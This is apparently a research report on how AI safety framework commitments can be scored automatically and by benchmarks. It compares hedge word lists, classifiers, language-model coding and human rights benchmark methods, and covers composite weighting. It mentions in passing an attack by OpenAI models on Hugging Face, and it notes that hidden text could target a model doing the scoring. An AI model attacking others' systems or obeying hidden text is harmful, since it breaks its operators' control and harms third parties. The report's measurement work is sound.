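A computer can score thousands of documents in the time a person needs for one. Researchers have used word lists, classifiers trained on labelled examples and, most recently, general language models that follow a codebook. This invented framework, reduced to five sentences, shows how they differ:

> - Page 4: "Release" means making a model available to the public.
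> - Page 9: We will not release a model that fails a test in Annex B.
> - Page 9: We may delay a release for other reasons.
> - Page 10: We may discover new risks after a release.
> - Page 31: The rule on page 9 shall not apply in cases that the chief executive approves.

A careful reader would see that the ban covers only public releases, that its strength depends on Annex B, and that the chief executive can set it aside. They would also notice that "may" on page 9 gives the company permission to delay, while "may" on page 10 expresses uncertainty about the future.

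### Word lists

A hedge is a word that shows an author is not fully vouching for a statement. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a contest in which programs had to find hedged sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Much of the biology text came from a collection of more than 20,000 sentences described in *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008). Linguists marked words of speculation and negation in these sentences, and how much of the sentence each word affects.

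Typical hedge cues include "may", "might", "should", "suggest", "likely" and "or". In the contest, one cue was enough to make a whole sentence uncertain. A program that looks up these cues calculates the share of a text's sentences that contain at least one. In the invented framework, it would flag only the two sentences with "may", for a score of 40 per cent. It cannot separate permission from uncertainty, probably because many of the cues came from scientific papers, which seldom give permission. It would also flag "we will test every model for biological or chemical risks", because of the "or".

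Farkas and colleagues also set a harder task, in which programs had to mark the part of the sentence that a cue affects. This matters for commitments because a hedge in the same sentence as a promise may not weaken the promise. In "we will withdraw the model, which may be unsafe", the word "may" applies only to the danger.

Counting "shall", "must" and "will" against "may" can score an escape clause as a firmer commitment, although the method seems closer to a measure of obligation. The invented framework has two mandatory verbs and two permissive ones. One of the mandatory verbs is in the exception on page 31, so adding that exception made the framework score as firmer. Negation causes similar errors, since "we shall not be required to pause" contains "shall not" but frees the company from a duty.

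Carrots & Sticks, a database of policies on corporate sustainability, publishes a "restrictiveness" score for how far a policy emphasizes language that compels or deters. According to its *Research Methodology*, scores from 0.6 to 0.9 are moderate, and those from 1.3 to 2.5 are very high. A separate score covers how directly this language applies to businesses, which helps with a law that mostly gives orders to ministries. But the methodology doesn't list the words behind the scores or compare the scores with human judgements, so a reader cannot tell what an increase from 0.8 to 1.4 means. Each score also covers a whole document, so a policy with many orders about paperwork could score high without restricting anything dangerous.

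*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026) gives good reason for caution about surface cues. Tao and colleagues put six imagined AI systems through eight online questionnaire-based tools that tell companies which duties the Act places on them, then searched the 48 resulting reports for 213 hedge cues from the contest. On average, 65 per cent of a report's sentences contained a cue, against 13 to 23 per cent in the earlier collections. They treat this comparison as a rough guide because the texts serve different purposes, and they accept that some hedging is appropriate when a tool lacks the facts.

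Of 220 sentences containing directive words such as "must", "should" and "need", 168 gave no instruction. One report included, under Article 50, the sentence "You need to follow these transparency obligations" but did not explain how. The tool that hedged least, with hedging cues in 34 per cent of its sentences, was not among the two best at using directive words for actual instructions. A report could therefore sound definite without including instructions the company could act on.

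The size of this problem depends on the definition of an instruction. When Tao and colleagues also counted statements of duty as actionable, the share of directive sentences that failed the test fell from 76 to 15 per cent. The looser definition probably suits a study of bindingness better, because "we must report every incident" is a real obligation even without a procedure. Under either definition, "should" is a problem because it is a typical hedge cue in the contest's guidelines and a directive word in the other test. A sentence containing it can therefore make a report look both less certain and more commanding.

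### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following a fixed list. People label several thousand passages, and the program adjusts itself to match their labels as closely as possible. It can then label new passages. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) did this for contracts in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*. They paid online workers to label 7,092 sentences from 23 leases by whether each sentence created a duty, entitlement, prohibition or permission for a named party, or stated that the party had no duty or no entitlement.

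The classifier receives the name of a party along with the sentence, because "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is a duty for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. This would help with AI safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI writes that its board "may" reverse decisions by the leadership, and a classifier of this kind could record that as a power of the board.

Sancheti and colleagues compared trained models with a program that searched for set phrases and used grammar to link each phrase to a party. About 80 per cent of the labels the program assigned were correct, but it found fewer than half of the labels it should have, because contracts also create duties with phrases like "agrees to" and "is responsible for". The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a method finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. Sancheti and colleagues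 tested both methods on leases first, then on two kinds of contract that the trained model had not seen.

| Contracts | Phrase program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Leases | 49 | 78 |
| Rental agreements | 33 | 69 |
| Employment contracts | 37 | 48 |

The model's score on leases fell to 58 when it was trained without the parties' names. On employment contracts, the score recovered to 65 after Sancheti and colleagues replaced the parties' names with random tokens in training, so the earlier score was low partly because the model had learned about tenants and landlords in particular. A safety framework differs from a lease even more than an employment contract does, because it has one author making promises about itself, and there is no reason to expect the score of 78 to carry over.

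The labels were also less reliable than one might assume from the scores. Agreement among the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions.

Permissions were the easiest category, because leases nearly always express them with "may". Prohibitions were among the hardest, because the negation can come several words before the verb, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may". *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) reports similar trouble with a network that classified whether one clause follows from or contradicts another. The network correctly treated "shall" as stronger than "may", but it often missed contradictions when the negation was in the first clause. It also failed on clauses with "will", the verb developers use for many of their firmest promises.

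Applied to the invented framework, a model trained on leases would probably label the ban on page 9 correctly as a prohibition. It would probably also label both "may" sentences as permissions, since leases would have given it few examples of the other meaning. It could not connect the ban to the exception on page 31, because Sancheti and colleagues' models process one sentence at a time, up to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. It also could not use the definition of "release", because the researchers removed definitions before the labelling began.

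### The cheap-talk index

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, turned the idea into a score for companies' annual reports. They started with ClimateBERT, a small language model that had received extra training on about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. Classifiers built on it identify the paragraphs that contain climate commitments, and then the ones that are specific. The score is:

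cheap-talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

A company with 40 commitment paragraphs, 24 of them non-specific, would score 0.6. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists only 1,000 labelled paragraphs for training the specificity classifier and 320 for testing it.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies, covering 2010 to 2020. Climate commitments increased by nearly 20 per cent in that period, while cheap talk increased by almost 80 per cent. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150 per cent and cheap talk by more than 60 per cent.

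Bingler and colleagues also examined three initiatives meant to improve what companies disclose. According to their slides on the study, companies that large investors had targeted through Climate Action 100+ had a cheap talk index 4 to 6 percentage points lower than comparable companies. Companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary disclosure recommendations had a higher index, by 3 to 8 points in most versions of the analysis. Companies whose targets were set through a scheme that checks them against climate science were no different from the rest. These are correlations, and investors may have chosen to press companies that were already becoming more specific. The researchers also test whether cheap talk goes with higher emissions, which is a question about conduct.

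The classifiers make many mistakes. Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-ModernBERT*, retested ClimateBERT and got F1 scores of 70.9 for commitments and 67.8 for specificity. They then trained 21 newer models on up to 6.4 billion tokens of climate text, and the best scores on each task were still below 72. Errors of this size matter more when comparing two companies than when measuring a trend across thousands of reports.

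Part of the difficulty may lie in the labels. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) describes the commitment label as covering future targets and actions already taken. *Climate-Eval* (2025), which appears to use the same data, describes it as covering planned or ongoing actions. A paragraph about a factory that a company insulated in 2015 would count under the first description but not the second. Either version would be too broad for safety frameworks, because a report of a past test doesn't commit a developer to another one.

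The index also gives each paragraph a single label, even if it has one exact promise and three vague ones. In the invented framework, the ban and the permission to delay could easily share a paragraph, which would probably count as one specific commitment. The index would exclude the warning about new risks, which contains neither a target nor an action. That is the right result for that sentence, but it also means a company could add any number of "we may" statements without affecting its score.

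This method also misses an exception on another page. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which uses the same classifiers to study American companies, notes that they were trained on paragraphs and cannot be applied directly to whole reports. Newer models of this type accept much longer passages, up to 8,192 tokens for Yu and colleagues' model, but the available tests consist mostly of sentences and paragraphs, so there is little evidence on how well these models use the extra length.

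### Language models with a codebook

A general language model needs no labelled examples. The researcher gives it the codebook and the documents, and it returns a code for each item, along with a quotation and a reason if the codebook asks for them. The researcher can change a rule by editing a sentence, without paying people to label everything again.

Calamai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with human labels. They tested six models on 29 sets of climate text, including the commitment and specificity data behind the cheap-talk index.

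| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies with a simple statistical model | 69 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 75 |
| Best general language model, given no examples | 70 |

The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small system from 2024 that today's models far surpass. But a better model might not have scored much higher. Calamai and colleagues examined 503 of GPT-4o-mini's apparent errors and found that the human label was plainly wrong in 17 per cent, more than one label was defensible in another 39 per cent, and the model was clearly mistaken in only 45 per cent. They suspect that the fine-tuned classifiers did better partly by learning the quirks of the people who wrote the labels.

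Word frequencies did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini on these tests. If a program that ignores word order can reproduce most of the labels, the labels mostly follow surface features, and a high score doesn't show that a method can interpret an exception or a definition. These datasets are also about climate, and there is much less evidence on legal or safety commitments. Zhu cites research by Pangakis and colleagues which found that language models' accuracy in labeling text varies by task, so researchers need to check it against human labels for each concept they measure.

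On the invented framework, a current model should easily distinguish the two meanings of "may", but how it then scores a sentence depends on the codebook. Under Zhu's inclusion rule, a commitment has the developer as its subject and a verb on the ladder from "must" to "may". "We may discover new risks" meets both conditions. The model should still drop the sentence, because another of Zhu's rules excludes descriptions of risks. Under a codebook without that exclusion, the model would score it as a very weak promise.

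The exception on page 31 is a harder case. A model that has the whole document can find it. But if the codebook asks for a separate grade for each commitment, the ban may still get a top score, and the exception may get none because its subject is a rule and not the developer. The codebook has to explicitly instruct the model to search the rest of the document for definitions, overrides and exclusions that affect each commitment, and to quote them. Annex B raises a similar problem. A model that receives the main text without the annex has no way to determine whether the tests are demanding, and it may give an answer anyway. The codebook should let it answer "cannot tell".

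### What researchers have tried on safety frameworks

Zhu's study appears to be the only published one that uses a computer to code the commitments in AI safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit group, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, but does not grade them. No one seems to have published hedge counts or cheap-talk indexes for frameworks, and training a classifier would be difficult because there are so few examples. Sancheti and colleagues trained theirs on 4,282 sentences, while Zhu's corpus contains 710 commitment instances, many of which are the same promise repeated in successive versions of a framework.

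For each revision, Zhu gave a Claude model the codebook, both versions of the framework, a list of candidate sentences and the developer's own account of the changes. The model had to support its codes with quotations, and Zhu verified all 2,130 quoted fields against the original texts. This rules out invented quotations but doesn't show that the codes are right.

The first run also raised six questions that the codebook did not settle, and Zhu answered them in a new version the next day. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and corrected 4 of the codes for the outcome of a change and 56 of the codes for whether the developer had announced it. The later agreement figures are also weaker for announcements. This is fairly encouraging for bindingness, because scoring it is closer to recognizing that a promise has become weaker than to recognizing whether the change was announced.

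Zhu's use of Claude raises a separate concern, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's frameworks account for more of the material changes in the study than any other company's. Nothing in the results suggests that Claude was lenient toward Anthropic, and most of the changes that Zhu's final codes record in Anthropic's largest revision are weakenings. Even so, Anthropic's rivals would find the results easier to accept if another company's model had also coded the texts.

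### Writing for the detector

Once companies know how a program scores their text, they can write for the program, as some already have in finance. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2021) that after researchers published a dictionary of words with negative meanings in finance, companies whose filings attracted many automated readers used those words less. Bingler and colleagues' slides cite this paper as a reason to avoid keyword methods.

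Companies can game each kind of program in a different way. A company can lower its count of "may" by writing "we will consider" instead of "we may", which leaves it just as free. It can probably raise its score from a specificity classifier by adding irrelevant detail, as in this invented sentence: "By 30 June, our 12-member panel will hold four meetings on whether to adopt release criteria." The sentence contains a date and two numbers, but the company could keep this promise without ever adopting any criteria.

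Single words are less likely to mislead a language model, but language models make trial and error easier. If the codebook and the model are both publicly available, a company can score its own draft, ask the model which changes would raise the score, and repeat until the score is high enough. A document could also contain hidden text addressed to the model, so a coder should extract the visible text before scoring it.

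Adapting to a score can make a commitment firmer, which is the measure's purpose, as when a company removes an override because the codebook penalizes overrides. It is a problem when the score rises but the same acts would break the commitment as before. Zhu sees this risk in the study's own recommendation that developers list every material change. A developer could nominally comply by publishing a marked-up text that shows every edit without flagging the material ones.

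Developers may have a reason to write commitments that sound firmer than they are. Under California's SB 53, a firm promise can lead to a fine, but a public ranking may embarrass a company that makes only loose ones. The easiest way to avoid both is to write a text with strong verbs and plenty of numbers that obliges the company to do very little.

Publishing the codebook and holding back only the test cases is a better defence against gaming than keeping the detector secret. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but nobody could check the scores, and a company with a poor score could fairly object. For each round, coders would write new situations, such as a failed test on the eve of a launch, and use the model to assess whether the text would still require the company to act. A company can prepare for unknown situations only by writing a commitment that holds in most of them. Human readers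 could then check a random sample of the answers, along with any framework whose score has risen sharply since its last version.

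## Corporate human rights benchmarks as models for scoring

Two organisations score companies on their published human rights commitments, using rules that the companies have always been able to read. Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit, has covered internet and telecommunications companies since 2015, and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has covered industries such as clothing, farming and mining since 2017. Both score much more than the wording of commitments, but they have already faced many of the problems involved in scoring AI safety frameworks.

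### How Ranking Digital Rights scores a policy

Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes 58 indicators in three categories: governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Each indicator contains one or more questions, called elements, and each answer earns points.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Yes, the company's published material meets the requirement | 100 |
| Partial | 50 |
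| No, the company has published something relevant but not what the question asks for | 0 |
| No disclosure found | 0 |
| Not applicable | Left out of the average |

The simplest version of indicator G1, on policy commitments, has one question, which is whether the company makes "an explicit, clearly articulated policy commitment" to human rights, including freedom of expression and privacy. Ranking Digital Rights takes this requirement from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should adopt formal public policies. A company that commits to privacy but doesn't mention freedom of expression gets partial credit, or 50 points. The current version also has a question about whether the company commits to protecting human rights when it develops and uses algorithms. If the same company had no such commitment, and the two questions counted equally, its score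 would fall to 25.

G1 tests whether an explicit commitment exists, not how tightly it binds. It has no questions about exceptions, amendments or what would count as a breach.

The scoring takes seven steps. One team collects the documents and proposes answers, a second team checks them, and staff settle the differences. Staff then compare the answers to each question across all the companies, which helps them catch similar policies that received different marks. They send the draft results to the companies, consider the replies, repeat the comparison and calculate the final scores. Because the second team sees the first team's answers, agreement between the teams would be weak evidence of reliability, as with Stelling and colleagues' reviewers.

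Companies can dispute a draft score, but researchers change it only in response to public documents, not private assurances, so any reader can check the result. Researchers also ignore anything a company publishes after a cutoff date. In the 2026 edition, they gave AT&T no credit for reporting that it blocks more than two billion spam calls a month, because it published the figure after the cutoff.

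### How the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores a commitment

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their social and environmental effects, now runs the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark. The topics it covers have stayed fairly stable, but their weights have changed.

| Subject | 2020 method | 2024 method | As applied in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 5% | 5% | 8% |
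| Board accountability | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Management systems and culture | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Human rights due diligence (finding and dealing with risks) | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Complaints and remedies | 15% | 20% | 34% |
| Specific practices, such as preventing child labour | 20% | 20% | Not scored |
| Responses to serious allegations | 20% | 20% | Not scored |
| Transparency | 10% | No separate area | No separate area |

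The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2021) scored most indicators at two levels in its 2020 method. On the indicator for commitment to respect human rights, a company earned one point for a public policy committing it to respect human rights or to one of several UN texts. It earned a second point if the policy also committed it to the UN Guiding Principles or to similar guidelines from the OECD. A company that met only the advanced requirements could earn only half a point.

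The alliance has since dropped this gate. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) scores every element as met or unmet, and no element depends on another. Stakeholders had complained that the old system was complex and hard to reproduce. The new one is simpler, but a company can now earn points for refinements without having the basics in place.

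The benchmark also has a list of wording that researchers accept or reject as a commitment.

| Usually accepted | Insufficient |
|---|---|
| "Is committed to respecting the rights under X" | "Strives to ensure X is respected" |
| "Adheres to X" | "Recognises the principles of X" |
| "Endorses the principles enshrined in X" | "Commitments are consistent with X" |
| "Policy is drafted in accordance with X" | "Commitments are informed by X" |

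The list rejects "strives", which would count as strong under the Toronto manual for G7 promises. It also distinguishes a policy "drafted in accordance with" a convention from commitments "consistent with" it, though the first doesn't clearly bind a company more than the second.

### How allegations of harm enter the score

The 2024 method includes a separate area for serious allegations. A severe allegation counts if it is recent, comes from an outside source and names the company. For example, an accident qualifies if it killed or seriously injured at least five people and the company allegedly neglected safety. A major accident can also qualify if only chance seems to have prevented that many deaths or serious injuries.

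When a company faces a qualifying allegation, researchers score whether it responded publicly, investigated with the people affected, improved its systems and provided a remedy. They do not judge whether the allegation is true. A company with no qualifying allegation receives the average of its scores in the other areas.

Under this rule, a serious allegation can raise a company's score. A company that scores 30 out of 100 in every other area gets a total of 30 if it faces no allegation. If it faces a serious allegation and responds perfectly, its total rises to 44 (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100). The company loses no points for the harm itself, so the score measures how it deals with accusations rather than how often it hurts people. Because of the averaging, a company also loses no points for abuses that nobody has reported.

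### Results up to 2026

Both systems are still producing results. Ranking Digital Rights joined the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024, became independent again in April 2026, and published new telecommunications scores in June. The alliance released its latest human rights results in January 2026, though its *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025) describes the narrower scoring as a temporary response to "current operational realities".

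| Edition | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights benchmark, 2019 | 195 | 105 companies scored below 20%, and one scored above 80% |
| Human rights benchmark, 2026 | 105 | Eni, an Italian energy company, led with 94.4 out of 100 |
| Ranking Digital Rights, telecommunications, 2022 | 12 | Average of 29 out of 100 |
| Ranking Digital Rights, telecommunications, 2026 | 12 | Average of 34; Telefónica led with 57 and Ooredoo came last with 14 |
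| Ranking Digital Rights, large technology platforms, 2025 | 14 | No company scored above 50 |

The two human rights editions are not comparable. For 2026, the alliance chose 105 companies because they already performed well for their sectors, and it left out the two areas most directly concerned with company conduct.

### Promises, descriptions and conduct

Companies tend to score better on policy than on practice. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) compares new results from three benchmarks, including KnowTheChain, which covers forced labour in food and drink companies. American companies lead on commitment and governance in KnowTheChain, but they fall behind on practical matters such as recruitment and average only 17 out of 100 overall.

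Some of the gap lies between what companies demand of others and what they accept for themselves. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* results for 2026, 87 per cent of companies put human rights requirements in supplier contracts, while 39 per cent commit to responsible purchasing. A supplier may therefore have to guarantee decent conditions to a customer that pays late and pushes down prices. Under Zhu's rule, which counts only sentences that bind the developer itself, demands on others would not raise a framework's score.

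The highest-ranked companies complicate the pattern. Eni scored 50 for policy commitments and Puma, in second place, scored 33.3, though both scored over 90 for management systems, due diligence and remedies. Policy commitments make up 8 per cent of the total, so Eni's missing commitments lowered its score by only four points. Readers can therefore learn little about what Eni had promised from its total of 94.4.

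Even the scores for practice come mostly from documents, because a typical element is scored on whether the company "describes" a process. The gap between policy and practice scores therefore partly reflects differences between two kinds of documents. A company can raise its practice score by hiring someone to describe its procedures in more detail, without changing the procedures.

Ranking Digital Rights found signs that this happens, though its method cannot prove it. MTN, an African operator, rose from sixth to second place in 2026 by improving its policies. It had left the Global Network Initiative, whose independent reviews hold member companies to account for how they handle government pressure, in 2024–25. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026), nearly all twelve operators published AI principles or human rights commitments about AI, but only two introduced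 concrete policies on AI development. None published data on the content or accounts it had restricted under its own rules.

### When the rules change

The benchmark's scoring of the commitment to respect human rights shows how much a change of method can matter. For example, a company's policy may always have committed it to respect human rights without ever mentioning the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD guidelines.

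| Method | Elements scored | Company's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Basic and advanced levels | 1 out of 2 (50%) |
| 2024 | Two independent elements | 1 out of 2 (50%) |
| As applied in 2026 | Only the basic element | 1 out of 1 (100%) |

The company's score on this indicator doubles even though its policy has not changed. The alliance reports that 80 per cent of companies improved on the previous edition, but this figure is informative only if it is based only on requirements that appear in both editions.

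Changes to a benchmark's criteria can also lower its scores. Most companies' scores fell in 2020 after Ranking Digital Rights added questions on targeted advertising and algorithms. Stanford University (2025) likewise reported that average scores on its AI transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the criteria had changed too.

Ranking Digital Rights has two good ways of making scores comparable across editions. Its *Score changes since 2022* (2025) compares technology companies only on questions asked in both editions, and finds that ten of 13 had improved. The organization also rescores old documents when it finds mistakes. Telefónica's published total was the same in 2026 as in the previous edition, but this reassessment had hidden a real decline in its policies.

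### Parent companies and subsidiaries

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark gives each corporate group one score. The score covers majority-owned subsidiaries, companies in which the group owns 20 to 50 per cent, franchises and many joint ventures. Because researchers often give credit for an example of good practice, one well-run factory can earn points for a group that has hundreds of others.

Ranking Digital Rights distinguishes between the parent company, the local operating company and the individual service. When a company's policies differ between countries, it generally evaluates the one for the home market, so it scores Meta on the privacy policy for American users. This probably makes some companies look better than they are. In *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), Ranking Digital Rights' director, Jan Rydzak, describes telecommunications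 companies as consistently less transparent outside their home markets.

For a safety framework, a coder should record which company makes the promise and which models the promise covers. A parent company could sell a model that its research subsidiary had promised to withhold, and neither a group average nor a score for the subsidiary alone would show this.

### Whether companies respond to being scored

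Ranking Digital Rights credits its index with helping to improve disclosure since 2015, according to its *2020 RDR Index methodology*. Nine of the 12 telecommunications companies improved again between 2022 and 2026. Executives also seem to take rankings seriously. In a 2015 survey of 853 senior executives, a public benchmark was the most popular choice of help in meeting human rights responsibilities.

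None of this shows that the scores caused the improvements. Ranking Digital Rights itself points to a European law on sustainability reporting, which stressed board oversight and risk management, the areas where telecommunications companies improved most. Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T had the three highest scores in 2022, but all three had become less transparent by 2026.

A better test would compare companies that entered a benchmark with similar companies that entered later or never did. The human rights benchmark's expansion in 2020 allowed this comparison, though companies chosen for their size might have improved faster anyway.

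Under the benchmark's 2020 rules, companies received a draft scorecard and could then publish new material on a special website before researchers fixed the final score. A company that scored zero on an item could therefore gain the point by publishing the missing sentence. If researchers published both the draft and final scores, readers could see more directly how much companies had changed their documents in response, but not whether anything else had changed.

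### What transfers to safety frameworks

Much of the benchmarks' procedure transfers easily to AI safety commitments. Researchers could publish each question, the accepted wording and the quotation behind each answer, give developers a chance to correct errors, and score only documents published before a fixed date. They should also distinguish "no" from "no disclosure found", so that readers can tell a framework that refuses outside audits from one that never mentions them, even though neither commits the developer to audits.

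The questions about allegations could apply to AI incidents, such as the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Researchers could check whether the developer had responded publicly, found the cause and changed its safeguards. They should not copy the averaged score for companies without allegations, because unions, journalists and campaigners can often uncover labour abuses, while a developer may be the only one that knows about a failure in internal testing. Counting disasters that only luck prevented would also suit AI safety, where the harms people most want to avoid have not yet happened.

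The phrases that the benchmarks accept as commitments transfer badly to AI. "Adheres to X" is a meaningful promise when X is an international convention on forced labour, because the convention defines the conduct, but a company that says "We adhere to responsible AI principles" can decide for itself what those principles require. Both benchmarks rely on the UN Guiding Principles for a shared account of what companies owe people, and on labour conventions and other standards for much of the detail.

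AI safety has no equivalent consensus. The criteria in the EU's Code of Practice apply only to the companies that sign it, and a developer could reasonably dispute the criteria that Stelling and colleagues borrowed from other industries.

Measuring how binding a commitment is requires less agreement about what developers ought to promise, because a coder can see that "we will not release" is firmer than "we may delay" without deciding which models are dangerous. Agreement becomes necessary when a score penalises omissions. Before a framework can lose points for not promising to limit the theft of models, someone has to decide that developers ought to make that promise.

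## Combining separate scores into one

A researcher who has scored obligation, precision, exits and verifiability can publish the four scores side by side or merge them into a composite score, a single number or grade for the whole commitment or framework. Most readers find one number much easier to use. To produce it, the researcher must choose a scale that turns judgements into numbers, a weight for each score, and a rule for combining them. Any of these choices can change which company ranks higher, even if everyone accepts the underlying scores.

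### How three instruments grade a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria in three groups. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is whether the company is likely to follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can check. Experts could apply the criteria in a survey, in an audit with access to confidential information, or in a Delphi study, where they grade separately, discuss their reasons, and can then revise their grades. The table compares this procedure with those of SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute.

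| | Alaga and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What graders score | 7 criteria, with 21 indicators as a guide | 65 criteria | 6 domains, with 37 indicators as evidence |
| Scale | A to F | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% | A+ to F, converted to points from 4.3 to 0 |
| Weights | None | Fixed and published for every criterion | Up to each reviewer within a domain; domains count equally |
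| Rule | No total recommended | Weighted averages, with some maximums | Average of reviewers, then of domains |

Stelling and colleagues sort their criteria into groups and the groups into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. A reader can trace any total back to individual judgements.

The Future of Life Institute has seven reviewers grade AI companies. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and decides which indicators matter most. This lets an expert give a disastrous failing the importance it deserves, which a fixed weight can't do. But the published grade doesn't show how much each indicator counted, and if one domain happened to get stricter reviewers, every company's grade in it would be lower. Safety frameworks are one of six domains, so they make up a sixth of the overall grade.

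### Seven steps of unequal size

Stelling and colleagues space the scores on their scale more closely at the ends because they think separating a missing practice from a barely mentioned one takes more precision than separating two middling ones. A criterion scores 0 if the framework doesn't mention it, 10 if it is barely acknowledged, 25 if partially addressed, and 50 if moderately addressed.

These labels rank the levels, but the averages also depend on the distances between them. Suppose one framework scores 25 on each of two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0 and 50. They tie at 25. If the seven levels were evenly spaced, 25 would become 33 and 50 would stay the same, so the first framework would lead 33 to 25. The definition of "partially addressed" doesn't show which spacing is right. The scale from "must" to "may" has the same problem, and its steps are also unevenly spaced.

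### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in the other, although people usually read weights as measures of importance. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out this mismatch, and adds that equal weighting is still a choice of weights and can hide the lack of evidence for them.

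SaferAI's weights show how odd the exchange rates can be. The criterion on pausing development when safeguards fall short makes up 20 per cent of its group, which is 65 per cent of its dimension, which is a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25 per cent

The criterion on covering risks known from the literature makes up 5 per cent of the total score. A company that deleted a perfect pause policy would lose 3.25 points, and could regain them by raising its coverage of known risks from 25 to 90 per cent. Stelling and colleagues don't recommend this trade, and few people worried about dangerous models would accept it, but a weighted average allows it.

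Weights also don't determine how much each score influences the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If the three scores are unrelated and publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications explain about 78 per cent of the variation in the total, and the others about 11 per cent each. Giving all three scores the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If only teaching and administration are then correlated, at 0.7, each has nearly three times the influence of publications.

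A statistic called the effective weight gives each component's share of the variation in a total. It is the covariance of the weighted component with the total, divided by the variance of the total. Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, partly because effective weights can be negative, but none is negative here. The published scores of SaferAI's twelve companies give these results:

| Dimension | Stated weight | Effective weight |
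|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | about 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | about 17% |
| Risk treatment | 25% | about 31% |
| Risk governance | 25% | about 31% |

Companies score most similarly on risk analysis and evaluation. That dimension contains the thresholds and the pause policy, the parts most relevant to bindingness.

### Averages, products and weakest links

Suppose a coder scores two invented frameworks from 0 to 1, where a high score for exits means the company cannot easily get out of its commitments.

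| | Obligation | Precision | Exits | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Framework B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which gives a lower result than the arithmetic mean when the scores are uneven. The minimum is the lowest score.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
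|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |

Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking. With the arithmetic mean, A leads as long as verifiability has less than 37.5 per cent of the total weight. With the geometric mean, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent.

The United Nations faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. The switch was disputed on New York University's DRI blog. A defender of the new index argued in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its results. A critic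 replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that changing the mean, with the data held constant, had substantially lowered many countries' scores.

Both were right, and the same would happen with safety frameworks. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same scores, so switching to it would lower almost every company's overall score, and companies with the most uneven scores would drop furthest.

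The geometric mean has a particular problem with zeros, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. A common fix is to add a small offset to every score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, gives this version, in which q is a score, w its weight and ε the offset:

product over all scores of ((q + ε) / (1 + ε))^w

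If A's verifiability fell to zero, its total would be 0 without an offset, 0.29 with an offset of 0.01 and 0.51 with an offset of 0.1. The total can therefore depend heavily on the choice of offset.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even with an A for everything else. They expect readers to average the grades anyway, so in a footnote they suggest a formula that multiplies the three groups, each with its own weight:

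(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

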